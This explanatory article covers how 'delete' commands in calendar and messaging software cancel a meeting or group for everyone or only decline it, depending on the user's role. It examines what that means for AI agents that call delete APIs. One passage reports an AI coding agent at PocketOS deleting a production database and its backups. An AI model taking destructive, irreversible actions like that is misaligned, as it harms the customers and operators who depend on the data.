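# Role-dependent effects of the same removal command in calendars and groups

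## Why can the same command affect one person or everyone?

Calendar and messaging programs let several people share items such as meetings and group chats, and let each of them remove those items. The effect of a removal depends on the person's role in that particular meeting or group. An invitee who deletes a meeting usually just declines it, while the organizer cancels it for everyone. When a member leaves a group, the group continues, but its owner, the account with final control, may be able to end it. People now give these requests to AI assistants, which have to turn a short sentence into one of these actions.

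### The budget meeting and the hiking group

Dana tells her assistant to "delete Thursday's budget meeting". Six other people are due to take part, Omar and five colleagues, and all seven use Google Calendar. In one version of the story Omar called the meeting. He is then its organizer, the person (or calendar) that a meeting belongs to and whose changes go out to everyone on the guest list. Dana is an attendee: she holds an invitation and can answer it. In the other version Dana is the organizer, and Omar is an attendee like the other five. The rules in Google's *Delete an event*, a help page for ordinary users, give these results:

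| Person | If Omar organized the meeting | If Dana organized the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | The meeting disappears from her calendar | The meeting disappears from her calendar |
| Omar | The meeting stays; Google tells him that Dana declines | The meeting disappears from his calendar |
| Each of the other five | The meeting stays | The meeting disappears from their calendar |

Dana's own row is the same in both columns, and the two outcomes differ only in what other people see. If she or her assistant checked her calendar afterwards, the request would seem to have worked equally well either way.

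The first column shows a decline, in which one attendee tells the organizer that she will not come and the meeting goes ahead. The second shows a cancellation, which calls the meeting off for everyone. The two deletions differ in their scope of effect, the set of people whose calendar, membership or data an action changes. The cancellation has a scope of seven people and the decline a scope of two, since Omar learns of the decline as well as Dana.

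Dana can make a mistake in either role. If she is the organizer and deletes the meeting only to clear her own Thursday, six people lose a meeting they still needed. If she is an attendee and deletes it believing she has called it off, it takes place without her. The first mistake affects more people and is harder to repair. Google Calendar keeps deleted events in a trash folder for 30 days, so Dana could restore the meeting, but Google notes that the guests would then have to answer the invitation again.

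In group chats too, the effect of a removal command depends on the user's role. Suppose someone in a WhatsApp hiking group says "get rid of the hiking group". An ordinary member can leave, which ends their own membership, and delete the chat from their own phone, but the group continues for everyone else. The owner, assumed here to be the group's only admin (a member with some management powers), can also delete the group for everyone. According to WhatsApp's *How to exit and delete groups as an admin*, an admin must first remove all the other members and then exit. In other apps, an admin may be able to manage members but not delete the group.

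### Copies of a shared thing

Dana and Omar each see their own copy of the budget meeting when they open their calendars. Inviting someone to an event "puts a copy of that event on their calendar", as Google explains in its guide for developers. Microsoft says that Outlook, its mail and calendar program, similarly creates an event automatically for a person who receives a meeting request. The budget meeting therefore exists as seven entries in seven calendars, and the calendar service keeps them in sync by passing changes from one to another.

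In Google Calendar, whether an attendee's change to an event affects other people's copies depends partly on the kind of change. If she gives her copy a different colour or adds a reminder, nobody else's copy changes. Other changes are shared. Programs that work with Google Calendar can attach hidden data to an event, and Google's *Extended properties* describes two kinds: private data, which sits on one attendee's copy, and shared data, which every attendee can see and edit.

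*Scheduling Extensions to CalDAV* (Daboo and Desruisseaux, 2012), the internet standard for this kind of scheduling, makes the server's behaviour depend on whether the entry belongs to the organizer or to an attendee. Deleting the entry is enough to make the server send messages to the other people concerned, so nobody has to decide separately to notify them. In effect, if Dana deletes an attendee's entry, the meeting loses one attendee, but if she deletes the organizer's entry, the other six entries are removed too.

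The organizer can be a calendar rather than a person. In one of Google's worked examples, the organizer of a team trip to Hawaii is the team's calendar, because somebody created the event there. The two colleagues in the example, Susan and Wei, are both attendees. Likewise, if Dana had created the budget meeting on a shared team calendar, she would not be its organizer. An assistant that inferred her role from who created the entry would get this case wrong.

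As with calendars, each member of the hiking group has their own copy, which is the chat on their phone. When the owner deletes the group, the other members lose their membership but keep their copies. They still see the group in their list of chats, with everything in it up to then, until they delete it themselves. But when the organizer deleted the budget meeting, the entry disappeared from everyone else's calendar. "Deleted for everyone" can therefore mean that the shared thing is over, that every trace of it has gone from other people's accounts, or both.

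A command's effect depends on the product as well as the user's role. In Telegram, another messaging app, users could at one time choose the scope by ticking a box. MakeUseOf, describing the Android version in about 2024, told readers to press "Delete and Leave Group" and then select "Delete the group for all members". ChatApp, which connects messaging apps to the software businesses use to track their customers, sells an automation that hides this choice. According to ChatApp's *Delete group*, its single command deletes a group completely in Telegram, but in WhatsApp it only makes the business's number leave. If that number was an administrator, its rights pass to another participant. A business that had tried the command only on WhatsApp would therefore get a much larger effect on Telegram.

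### What changes when an assistant does the deleting

When someone opens the budget meeting in Google Calendar, the button for removing it hints at their role. The organizer sees "Delete event", while an attendee sees "Remove" or "Remove from this calendar". Many people probably click without noticing the wording, but it is there when they decide. Dana doesn't see the button because she gave her command to an assistant by voice.

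Google (2025) announced in May that people could ask Gemini, its AI assistant, to create, delete or edit calendar events from the Gmail app on their phones. The sample requests in Google's help page *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* include "Cancel my next meeting with [name]" and, for an event someone has already canceled, "Remove it from my calendar". Neither request shows whether the user is the organizer. According to the same page, users can undo a change with a button, but this does not recall an email already sent to guests about the change.

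An assistant that does such work is an agent, an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating software. In December 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined the term more narrowly. It reserved "agent" for systems in which a large language model (the kind of AI that reads and writes text) directs its own steps and use of tools, and used "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has set the steps beforehand. In Dana's case, the programmer of a workflow can write a fixed rule that looks up the organizer before any deletion. With an agent in Anthropic's sense, the model has to decide at the time whether to look up the organizer, unless the software around it imposes such a rule.

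A tool is an operation that an agent can call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting language models to other software, gives each tool a name, a text description and a schema listing the parameters it expects. The model reads these and chooses which tool to call and with what values. A tool for deleting calendar events might need only the event's identifier. Dana's agent would then send a call of the same form whether she was the organizer or an attendee, and the call would contain nothing about Omar or the other five.

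The standard recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. But a prompt helps Dana only if it includes the fact she is missing. She would answer yes to "Delete 'Budget meeting'?" in both versions of the story.

### Role and permission

The calendar's access controls don't catch the problem because they check permission, meaning what an account may do, and not a person's role in a meeting. Google Calendar's access levels are none, seeing only when someone is busy, reading, writing and owning. Google calls these levels "roles", but they are permissions that a person holds over a whole calendar. By default, every user has owner access to their own main calendar and cannot give it up. Dana therefore has owner access both when she attends Omar's meeting and when she runs her own, so the check lets her delete either entry without a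 warning.

Microsoft's *Delete event*, which documents part of its programming interface for calendars, lists the same permission for organizers and attendees, the right to read and write calendars. The request contains only the event's address and the caller's credentials. If the event is a meeting and the calendar is the organizer's, the service sends the attendees a cancellation before it replies. A successful deletion returns a code meaning "no content" and an empty reply, so an agent that had not already looked up Dana's role could not learn it from the response.

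Microsoft also provides a separate cancel operation, which does check role. An attendee who calls it gets the error "You need to be an organizer to cancel a meeting." Microsoft says this operation differs from delete in that only organizers can use it and they can include a personal message. The role check doesn't prevent accidental cancellations through delete, though. If the agent tries to cancel Omar's meeting on Dana's behalf, the service stops it and no harm follows. But if the agent deletes Dana's own meeting, thinking it is only tidying her calendar, the service goes ahead and six people receive a cancellation.

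Some products tie the permission to the role. In NetSuite, Oracle's business software, only the organizer can delete an event, according to Oracle's *Deleting an Event*. This restriction stops attendees, but it doesn't help an organizer who only wants to drop out herself. If she uses the delete command, NetSuite deletes the event without notifying the attendees, who may find out only when they look for it.

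The same weakness appears outside calendars. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who said that customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. This case did not involve anyone's role towards a shared object, but the fact that the provider carried out the call did not show that the call was wise.

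### Three separate questions

Dana's four-word command leaves her agent with three things to find out, which are easy to confuse. The first is what the words mean. "Delete" may mean "take this off my calendar", "tell them I'm not coming" or "call it off". People use "cancel" nearly as loosely. An attendee might say "cancel my Thursday meeting" even though she has no power to call it off.

What the software does depends on Dana's role, the product and the operation the agent calls, not on how she words her request. If the agent sends Microsoft's service a delete call for a meeting on the organizer's calendar, the attendees get a cancellation, whatever Dana intended.

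The last is what Dana wants, and the agent can't determine that from her role alone. Suppose it looks up the meeting and finds that she is the organizer, so deleting the entry will cancel the meeting for seven people. She may want that, because the budget is finished and there is nothing left to discuss. Or she may have a dentist's appointment on Thursday and expect the other six to meet without her. In that case, deleting the entry is the wrong action, even though she used that word and has permission to do it.

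## What happens when an organizer deletes an event, and when an attendee does?

Dana's agent can send the same request in both versions of the budget meeting, so the system that receives it has to tell the two cases apart. In CalDAV, the standard that lets calendar programs keep events on a shared server, the server does this. Daboo and Desruisseaux describe the procedure in enough detail to trace a deletion from the request to the last message it triggers. Google, Microsoft and the Russian company Yandex have their own rules, which are easier to understand after the standard's.

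### How the server works out a person's role

A CalDAV event is a short text file. Its ORGANIZER line holds the organizer's address, usually an email address, and each person invited has an ATTENDEE line. The server keeps a list of each user's addresses, because many people have more than one. When someone deletes an event, the server searches the file for the addresses listed for the calendar's owner.

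If the ORGANIZER line matches, the entry is the organizer's. If that line has someone else's address but an ATTENDEE line matches, the entry is an attendee's. If neither matches, as with a dentist's appointment Dana entered for herself, the server deletes the entry without contacting anyone.

The file has no field for Dana's role, so the server determines it at each change by comparing addresses. It uses the calendar owner's addresses, even when someone else, such as a secretary or an agent, sends the request.

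### One request, two kinds of message

To delete the budget meeting, Dana's calendar program sends a line such as `DELETE /calendars/dana/work/budget.ics`. DELETE is a standard command in HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, and the rest is the entry's location. The line is the same whether Dana organizes the meeting or attends it.

If Dana organizes the event and deletes it, the server sends a message of type CANCEL to each person listed in the ATTENDEE lines, skipping Dana if she listed herself. Six messages go out. The message types come from an older standard, *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in December 2009. Under iTIP, a CANCEL comes from the organizer, who must send one to every attendee the cancellation affects.

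The organizer also uses CANCEL to uninvite one person from a meeting that is still going ahead. The message must include a line giving the event's status as CANCELLED if it calls off the whole meeting, and must omit that line if it only uninvites someone. A program that checks only the message type could therefore mistake the removal of one guest for the cancellation of the whole meeting.

When the CANCEL arrives, the server finds Omar's entry and updates it, even though Dana may have no right to open or edit his calendar. Daboo and Desruisseaux point out that a scheduling message can change entries in calendars that its sender could not normally read or write. The server checks only whether Omar accepts scheduling messages from Dana. Her power over the other six copies thus comes from her role in the meeting.

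Now suppose Omar organizes the meeting and Dana sends the same DELETE. The server sends one message, a REPLY to Omar that gives Dana's participation status as DECLINED. In iTIP, a REPLY to an invitation must contain exactly one ATTENDEE line, with the address of the person replying, so it can't change anyone else's attendance or cancel the meeting.

After the server updates Omar's entry, it should also send Dana's new status to the other attendees, whose copies then show that she isn't coming. Her decline therefore changes data in seven calendars, as many as a cancellation would. Daboo and Desruisseaux call this kind of update "inconsequential" for the people who receive it, because it doesn't affect their own participation. An agent that estimated harm by counting the calendars a deletion changes would rate the two deletions as equal, so it would also have to consider what happens to each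 copy.

### The rule and its exceptions

Written as a short program, the standard's rule looks like this:

```
when a DELETE arrives for an event in calendar C:
    own = the addresses of C's owner

    if the event's ORGANIZER is in own:
        for each ATTENDEE who is not in own:
            if SCHEDULE-AGENT for that attendee is SERVER or absent:
                send CANCEL to that attendee

    else if there is an ORGANIZER and some ATTENDEE is in own:
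        if SCHEDULE-AGENT for the organizer is SERVER or absent,
        and the request does not carry "Schedule-Reply: F":
            send REPLY (DECLINED) to the organizer

    remove the event from C
```

SCHEDULE-AGENT is a setting on an ORGANIZER or ATTENDEE line that determines who delivers messages to that person. By default, it is set to SERVER, and the server delivers them. CLIENT leaves delivery to the user's own calendar program, and NONE means that nobody sends anything. Since each attendee has a separate setting, one deletion could send a CANCEL to four of Dana's colleagues and nothing to the other two.

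If an organizer changes an attendee from SERVER to NONE, the server immediately sends that attendee a CANCEL, so the organizer can't use this setting to remove a meeting quietly at the last moment.

An attendee can, however, delete an event without the server notifying the organizer. To do this, her program adds the header `Schedule-Reply: F` (F for false), an extra line sent with the HTTP request. Daboo and Desruisseaux included this header because people sometimes need to delete unwanted invitations without responding to the sender, for security or privacy reasons.

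Organizers have no equivalent header. CalDAV uses messages to update other people's copies, so if Dana could delete her own meeting without sending any, it would stay on her six colleagues' calendars. An attendee who deletes a meeting without sending a message does less damage, since Omar only expects one more person than will come.

The server also applies the rule without a DELETE command when a program moves an event out of a calendar into an ordinary folder, or overwrites a meeting with a version that no longer has an organizer and attendees. If a program archived Dana's future meetings by moving their files to such a folder, it would cancel the ones she organizes.

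In the standard's example of a repeating meeting, Cyrus invites Bernard to a document review on five consecutive days. Bernard declines the second day by changing his status for that date, and the entry stays in his calendar. He deletes the third day, which his program records as an excluded date. In both cases the server sends Cyrus a REPLY marked DECLINED, so Cyrus can't tell from these messages which day is still in Bernard's calendar.

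### Deleting a whole calendar

A DELETE can also target a calendar instead of an event. The server must then apply the removal rule to every meeting in it. Suppose Dana deletes a calendar with three meetings that she organizes for six people each and ten that she attends. Unless an exception applies, her one request produces 18 CANCELs and ten REPLYs.

The standard lets a server give each user a default calendar, where new invitations arrive, and requires the server to refuse any attempt to delete it. This protection doesn't cover Dana's Projects calendar.

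Outlook users have the same problem. *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a post on a forum for calendar programmers, came from a developer building software for multi-day itineraries. Each itinerary was a calendar with invited attendees. To withdraw one that wasn't quite ready, the developer had to delete the calendar and its events, which sent so many cancellation emails that the developer asked whether this was normal.

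Google doesn't let users delete their main calendar either, though they can clear every event from it. Since November 2025, each additional calendar has had a single "data owner", and nobody else can delete it. Google said it made the change partly to prevent unintended actions. But a data owner who has forgotten that the calendar contains meetings with guests can still delete it.

### Google's single delete

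Google's programming interface has one method for removing an event. Google's *Events*, the reference page for the method, lists only a calendar identifier and an event identifier as required. It doesn't mention roles, so a developer who read only that page wouldn't learn that the call has different effects for organizers and attendees.

The caller can use the sendUpdates setting to choose which guests are notified of the deletion: "all", "externalOnly" (only guests who don't use Google Calendar) or "none". Schedule-Reply is similar, but it lets an attendee control whether the organizer is notified that she has left. Google describes sendUpdates as a setting for notices to guests, and doesn't explain whether "none" also stops the notice an organizer gets when an attendee removes a meeting.

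An organizer who deletes an event with "none" risks leaving it on the calendars of guests who don't use Google Calendar. When Google introduced the setting in October 2018, it said programs could now keep guests on other calendar systems in sync without sending too many optional emails to Google Calendar users. Google updates its own users' copies, so they don't need the email, but guests on other systems do. If Dana deleted her meeting with "none", it would disappear from her Google colleagues' calendars without notice, while a guest on Outlook would probably still have it on the calendar and turn up. Google suggests using "none" to suppress notices during a migration, when nobody is actually cancelling anything.

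Even with a notice, Google and Outlook show the deletion differently. *Unable to delete Microsoft Outlook Events*, another developer's forum post, describes a host on Google who deletes an event after inviting a guest on Outlook. The event disappears from the host's calendar, but the guest's copy remains with "Canceled event:" in front of its title. The developer wanted that copy removed too, but it is useful to the guest as an explanation of what happened to the meeting.

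A program can also use Google's interface to decline an event without deleting it. Each attendee has a response status in the event's record, and the program can change the user's own to "declined". According to Google's page on these fields, also titled *Events*, a deleted event has the status "cancelled" both when an organizer has deleted it and when an invited person has removed it from their own calendar. If Dana's agent finds the budget meeting marked "cancelled" in her calendar, the meeting may still be going ahead.

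When an event has lost its organizer, deleting any remaining copy removes only that copy. To clear the event everywhere, according to Google's *Remove deleted users' events from a calendar*, written for administrators of company accounts, the administrator has to delete it from each invitee's calendar or ask the invitees to do so themselves.

The changelog for Google's Calendar API, which runs to 3 November 2026, lists no changes to how event deletion works since Google added sendUpdates.

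### Microsoft's three operations and Yandex's restriction

Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access Outlook calendars, has separate operations for deleting, cancelling and declining an event. All three require the same permission, so an agent that can call one can call the others.

Only organizers can use Cancel, which lets them add a comment. It moves the event to the organizer's Deleted Items folder and can apply to a single date in a series. An attendee who tries to cancel gets an HTTP 400 error ("Bad Request"), and Microsoft documents no other effect.

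The decline command turns down an invitation. The caller can include a comment and, if the organizer allows it, propose another time. The sendResponse setting, which is true by default, determines whether the organizer receives the response. Proposing a new time with sendResponse set to false returns a 400 error. Microsoft doesn't document what happens when an organizer calls decline on their own meeting.

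Deleting an event from the organizer's calendar cancels the meeting. For an attendee's calendar, Microsoft documents only that the event is removed, so a developer can't tell whether the organizer will be notified. If the organizer should know, declining the event is safer.

Neither delete nor cancel has a setting to stop messages to attendees. In *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, a request on a Microsoft forum, developers ask for such a setting when creating or updating events, because their software already notifies attendees by other means or is only copying past events. A commenter finds it baffling that EWS, Microsoft's older interface, lets developers turn these emails off while Graph doesn't.

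"Delete" has only one meaning in Yandex's calendar, compared with two in Google Calendar. According to Yandex's *Deleting an event*, only the organizer can delete an event, and doing so cancels the meeting for all participants. Anyone else who doesn't want to take part has to reject the invitation.

| Operation | If the organizer calls it | If an attendee calls it | Can the caller suppress the messages? |
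|---|---|---|---|
| CalDAV DELETE | Cancels for everyone | Declines | Only an attendee can |
| Google delete | Cancels for everyone | Removes her copy and declines | Yes for notices to guests; not documented for the notice to the organizer |
| Microsoft Graph delete | Cancels for everyone | Removes her copy; notice to the organizer not documented | No setting |
| Microsoft Graph cancel | Cancels for everyone | Fails with code 400 | No setting |
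| Microsoft Graph decline | Not documented | Declines | Yes |
| Yandex delete | Cancels for everyone | Not available | Not documented |

### Does deleting a meeting in Outlook tell the organizer?

The gap in Microsoft's developer documentation matters more because users have received contradictory answers about what Outlook itself does when an attendee deletes a meeting.

In August 2024, a user called Jacob522 asked on Microsoft's support forum, *Is deleting a meeting from the calendar the same thing as declining* (2024). A forum moderator, Eben Ezer Tres, replied that it was not, and that deleting would remove the meeting from the user's calendar without notifying the organizer or the other attendees. In October, another user replied angrily that this had once been true, but that Microsoft now forced people to "delete and decline". Jacob522 accepted the second answer.

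A difference between two versions of Outlook explains much of the disagreement. In November 2024, a graduate student asked how to delete seminar invitations without declining them one by one (Hebelehubele, 2024, *How can I delete an event from my outlook calendar without declining*). The older desktop program, classic Outlook, allowed this. In its replacement, new Outlook, the delete button offered only "delete & decline" and "cancel", which presumably leaves the meeting in place. Other users were still reporting the same restriction in May 2025.

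Several of them were receiving junk invitations that went onto their calendars automatically, and they feared that declining one would confirm to the spammer that their address was in use. Daboo and Desruisseaux had provided for this twelve years earlier with the Schedule-Reply header.

According to a Microsoft help page, the invitation is an email, separate from the meeting that Outlook puts on the calendar when the email arrives. If the user deletes only the email, the meeting stays on the calendar as tentative. To remove it, the user can right-click the meeting in the calendar, choose Decline or Delete, and then pick any of the response options. Since Delete also leads to a choice about responding, the moderator's claim of "no notification" was too simple. According to Microsoft's page on answering invitations, the organizer receives the response unless the attendee chooses not to send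 it.

By March 2026, new Outlook and Outlook on the web had an "Email organizer" box for this choice. An attendee who unticks it can decline without sending a notification.

In current versions, classic Outlook appears to let an attendee who deletes a meeting from the calendar choose whether to send a response. New Outlook appears to treat the deletion as a decline, but an attendee can avoid emailing the organizer by declining with "Email organizer" unticked. User reports about new Outlook's delete button end in May 2025, so Microsoft may since have added an option to delete without sending a response.

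An agent that operates Outlook's screen would see these choices, but one that calls delete through Graph is not asked to choose. How Outlook's buttons behave also doesn't show what the Graph call does.

The steps for an organizer are more explicit in Outlook. She opens the meeting, chooses "Cancel Meeting" in classic Outlook or "Cancel" in the new version, can add a note, and then must press a send button. Microsoft describes that last step as alerting the attendees, so she learns before she finishes that they will be notified.

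### One verb or several?

There is a good case for using one delete command for both roles. The server has the organizer's address and applies the rule the same way every time. An attendee's deletion can only produce a decline, so her program can't call off the meeting by mistake. It also can't fail to tell the organizer. The command removes the event from the user's own calendar, whatever their role.

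The drawback is the one already met with the budget meeting: the effect follows from the user's role, whatever she wanted.

Suppose Dana wants to call off a meeting she thinks she is running, but Omar is the organizer and she is only an attendee. If the calendar uses a single delete command for both roles, the command sends a decline and reports success to her agent. Microsoft's separate cancel operation is clearly better here because it returns an error that identifies the problem, so the agent can go back to Dana.

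In the opposite mistake, Dana is the organizer but thinks she is only a guest, and she wants to leave the meeting. If organizers and guests share one delete command, her agent's call sends six cancellations. With separate commands, her agent would call decline. Microsoft doesn't document what happens when an organizer does this, but it describes decline only as a way to answer an invitation, so the system seems much more likely to reject the call than to cancel the meeting for everyone.

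The protection depends on the agent picking the specific verb, and Microsoft makes that less likely by also offering delete, the obvious match for Dana's request to "delete Thursday's budget meeting". Two of Microsoft's three operations therefore offer the protection, but delete has the same weakness as Google's operation. This doesn't account for how much the descriptions written for agents influence their choice.

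Separate commands for declining and deleting don't help either if the program carries out both as a deletion. In the bug report *google calendar*, a user of Evolution, a mail and calendar program for Linux, clicked "Decline" on an invitation and found that the program had deleted the event from Google Calendar instead of marking it declined. The user had also picked the wrong calendar from a menu, a shared one they had permission to edit, so the click deleted the meeting for everyone. The user noted that Google's own website handled the same decline correctly.

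Another approach keeps the same removal command but makes sending messages an explicit option. In JMAP Calendars, a newer draft standard, this option is called sendSchedulingMessages, and a user of one mail server describes it in *JMAP Calendar scheduling does not generate invitations for internal attendees*. Having to set it reminds the programmer that other people are involved, but doesn't establish whether the user wants the meeting to end.

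For an agent, commands that fail when the role is wrong are the better design. An error adds one more exchange with the user, which is far less harmful than an unwanted cancellation. But the benefit is much smaller if the agent also has an all-purpose delete command. Yandex's rule avoids that by giving "delete" one meaning, though attendees then have to go elsewhere to do something most of them would call deleting.

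None of these designs helps an organizer who knows her role but has a dentist's appointment on Thursday and wants the others to meet without her. In every product compared here, deleting the event cancels the meeting, so she needs to edit it instead. In Google's attendee list, an organizer who also attends has her own entry, and a program can set her response to "declined" without cancelling the meeting. CalDAV also lets an organizer be an attendee of her own meeting, with her own participation status. An agent asked to "delete" the event would miss this option if it considered only removal operations.

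## Whose role counts, and what happens when software gets it wrong?

When Dana deletes a meeting from her own calendar, she both gives the command and owns the calendar. Often a delegate gives the command instead. A delegate is a person or program with permission to act in someone else's account or calendar, such as an executive's assistant or an AI agent that edits its user's calendar. The effect of a delegate's deletion usually depends on the role of the calendar's owner. Daboo and Desruisseaux specify that the server sends its messages on behalf of that owner, whoever made the change.

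### An assistant with access to two calendars

Suppose Omar organizes the budget meeting, and his assistant, Lena, is one of the guests. She can edit his calendar as well as her own, so she sees two entries for the meeting. If she deletes the entry in her own calendar, a CalDAV server sends Omar a notice that she has declined. If she deletes the entry in his, the server sends six cancellations, including one to Lena. The result depends on which calendar she uses, even though her command and her role as a guest are the same in both cases.

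An AI agent working for Lena would find the same two entries. If she tells it to "delete Thursday's budget meeting", it has to pick a calendar before it picks an operation. Google's delete method requires a calendar identifier, and here that identifier determines whether the meeting is cancelled. The agent needs to check whether the owner of the calendar it is about to change organizes the meeting. Checking whether Lena organizes it wouldn't help, because she doesn't, and the agent could still cancel it by deleting Omar's entry.

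Omar's calendar also contains meetings that other people organize. If Lena deletes one of those, she declines it in Omar's name, and the organizer has no reason to suspect that Omar didn't make the decision.

An organization can limit a delegate's permissions. CalDAV has separate privileges for sending invitations and sending replies, so in principle a server could let Lena answer Omar's invitations without letting her send messages as the organizer. In July 2026, Google added an access level that lets a delegate change any event except private ones, which appear only as busy time. Omar could use it to keep an assistant or agent from changing a sensitive meeting or seeing its details, but it doesn't distinguish between meetings he runs and meetings he attends.

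Delegates can also affect what an organizer hears about. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is finally fixing one of Calendar's most annoying meeting features* that from 28 August organizers or their delegates could choose not to receive emails about guests' responses. If Lena turns these emails off for Omar and Dana's agent then declines a meeting by mistake, Omar won't get an email that might lead him to ask Dana why.

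### Shared calendars and Google's data owner

On a team calendar, someone can act as the organizer without realizing it. In Google's example of a trip to Hawaii, the team's calendar is the organizer, and Susan and Wei are attendees. If Susan can edit the team calendar and deletes the trip there, this should cancel it for Wei too. If she removes it from her own calendar, she only declines her own invitation.

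Deleting the whole team calendar affects more people, and Google has restricted who can do that. Its term "secondary calendar" covers any calendar a user creates and group calendars that others share with them. University of Michigan's *Changes to secondary calendar management in Google Calendar* explains that ownership used to depend on the "Make changes and manage sharing" permission, which several people could hold at once. Google's *Improving secondary calendar management with dedicated owners*, published on 11 November 2025, announced that each secondary calendar would have a single data owner, the only person who can delete it.

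Google said it gave each calendar a single owner for data governance. A calendar now follows the policies that apply to its owner, such as where Google stores the data. Google also restricted deletion to prevent unintended actions. It didn't list them, but an obvious one is a team member deleting a shared calendar for everyone when she only wants it off her own screen.

The owner can no longer remove a calendar from her list either, though she can hide it. Google's *Automatic addition of owned secondary calendars to your calendar list* (January 2026) announced that all the calendars a person owns would appear in the list on their settings page. BetaNews' *Secondary Google Calendars are being promoted* quotes Google's advice that owners who no longer want to manage a calendar can delete it "permanently for all subscribers", or transfer it to someone else and unsubscribe while the team goes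 on using it. If Dana tells her agent to "get rid of the Projects calendar", which she owns, she might only want to hide it or transfer it, and her colleagues would keep it in both cases.

The restriction covers the calendar as a whole. Google announced no similar restriction for the events inside it, so a colleague with editing rights can presumably still delete those one by one.

Google may also have named the wrong person as owner of an older calendar, because it assigned these owners automatically from existing permissions. In the University of Michigan's tests, the role went to the creator if the creator still had the sharing permission. But Google hadn't told the university how it chose an owner when the creator had left or when nobody held that permission. The university advises anyone who spots a mistake to contact the assigned owner and ask for a transfer.

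The data owner of a new calendar is the account that made the request to create it. Google therefore recommends that programs create calendars while signed in as a user. If an agent created a team calendar under its own account, only that account could delete it.

### When ownership moves

An owner who transfers a secondary calendar has to pick someone in the same organization who already has access to it. According to the University of Michigan, the recipient gets an email and has 60 days to accept. The original owner keeps the role until the recipient accepts. After the transfer, the original owner can still edit the calendar and manage its sharing, but can't delete it.

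When an administrator transfers a secondary calendar to a new owner, Google sends no email and does not ask the recipient to confirm. On 18 June 2026, Google's *Improved management of secondary calendars via the Calendar API* (2026) announced a method that lets an administrator's program transfer a single calendar. Administrators could already make transfers from their console, but according to Google's instructions, the console moves all of a person's secondary calendars together. Google's *Calendars*, the reference page for the new method, requires the calendar's identifier, the new owner's email address and a setting that invokes the caller's administrator rights.

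Dana could therefore become the owner of a calendar without hearing about it. Suppose her agent tried to delete the calendar last month and Google refused because somebody else owned it. The same call today could remove the calendar for the whole team, so the earlier refusal doesn't mean it's safe to try again.

Google built the method because, under an upcoming policy, deleting an owner's account would permanently delete that person's secondary calendars. Google's *An update on secondary calendar lifecycle changes and a new API* (2026) gives the start date as 27 April 2026 for personal accounts and 5 October for organizations. Google postponed the change for organizations after customers asked for better tools to move calendars first. In the meantime, Google would give an ownerless calendar to someone with the sharing permission. Once the policy applies, an administrator who deletes a former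 employee's account may also delete a calendar that a whole department uses.

### Meetings whose organizer has gone

Meetings on a person's main calendar follow a different rule. If Omar leaves the company and an administrator deletes his account without dealing with his meetings, they remain on the guests' calendars with nobody able to change or cancel them. They also keep their meeting rooms booked. Google's *Cancel or transfer events or secondary calendars before deleting a user* gives the administrator several options, which have very different results for the other guests:

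| What the administrator does | What happens to Omar's future meetings | Who can then call them off |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends his account | They stay | Only a super administrator |
| Deletes his account and nothing more | They stay, with no organizer | Nobody in one step |
| Deletes his account with automatic cancellation switched on | They stay for 21 days, then Google cancels them without notice | Google does so |
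| Cancels his meetings | They end, and guests get no notice | The administrator has done so |
| Transfers his meetings to a colleague | Those with guests or booked rooms move to the colleague, except private ones, which Google cancels | The colleague |

Google omits the notices to avoid sending guests too many emails. If a group planned to keep meeting without Omar, the event would disappear from their calendars, and they might not notice until the day of the meeting.

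After a transfer, Google puts the meetings in a new secondary calendar and adds it to the colleague's list. If Dana is that colleague, deleting the budget meeting there would presumably cancel it for everyone, though a week earlier she could only decline. If she also kept her own copy as a guest, she would, like Lena, have two similar-looking entries with different effects when deleted.

The organizer's copy of a meeting can also go missing while the organizer is still there. According to Microsoft's *Meeting missing from organizer's calendar*, a fault in Outlook, fixed in August 2024, left some new meetings on attendees' calendars but not on the organizer's. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Office 365 (How To) Outlook Calendar* describes organizers whose copy was deleted but for whom Outlook sent no cancellation. An agent that looked only at such an organizer's calendar would conclude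 that no meeting existed, even though the guests still planned to come.

### The iPhones that took over meetings

In the autumn of 2012, some iPhones recorded the wrong person as a meeting's organizer, and people who declined an invitation canceled the meeting for everyone. Apple had released iOS 6, a new version of the iPhone operating system, in mid-September. Many employees connected their phones to Exchange, Microsoft's mail and calendar server, through the ActiveSync protocol.

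MacRumors' *Fortune 500 Company Urging Employees Not to Upgrade to iOS 6* (2012) published a very large company's memo to its staff. Declining an appointment on an iOS 6 device sometimes sent a cancellation to all the attendees, when it should have sent a decline only to the organizer. The company told employees not to upgrade, and told those who already had iOS 6 not to accept or decline anything on the device.

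University of Arkansas' *Exchange Calendaring Issues in iOS 6* warned that, on other people's calendars, such a meeting appeared to have been cancelled by its organizer. University of Oxford's *iOS6 devices hijack ownership of an Exchange meeting* explained that someone who accepted an invitation might take over the meeting and receive its later updates and confirmations. One user in the Apple support thread *iOS6, iDevices, and strange Outlook/Exchange Calendaring behavior* (2012) had apparently cancelled a colleague's meeting that he had accepted about four weeks before and not touched since.

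The affected attendee couldn't find the error by checking on a computer. According to Microsoft's *Meeting in attendee's Calendar loses track of the meeting organizer*, Outlook and its web version still showed the original organizer.

### How an attendee became the organizer

The most detailed account of the mechanism comes from an anonymous reader whose former employer ran Exchange for tens of thousands of people. Engadget's *Exchange/iOS "meeting hijack" history goes back well before iOS 6* (2012) printed the steps that reproduced the fault there:

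1. Someone creates a meeting in Outlook and invites a mailing list from outside the company's Exchange system.
2. A member of the list accepts, and the meeting appears on that person's iPhone.
3. During a later synchronization, the phone fails to identify the organizer and enters its own user in that field.
4. Exchange accepts the change and now holds a separate copy of the meeting with a different organizer.
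5. The iPhone user declines. Exchange treats this as coming from the organizer and sends notices to everyone, and the meeting sometimes disappears from other calendars.

The reader's team first saw the problem around iOS 4.3 and reproduced it with iOS 4, 5 and 6. The fault therefore predates iOS 6, though the reader's former colleagues found that it had become worse. Microsoft's support staff saw a marked increase in calls after iOS 6 was released.

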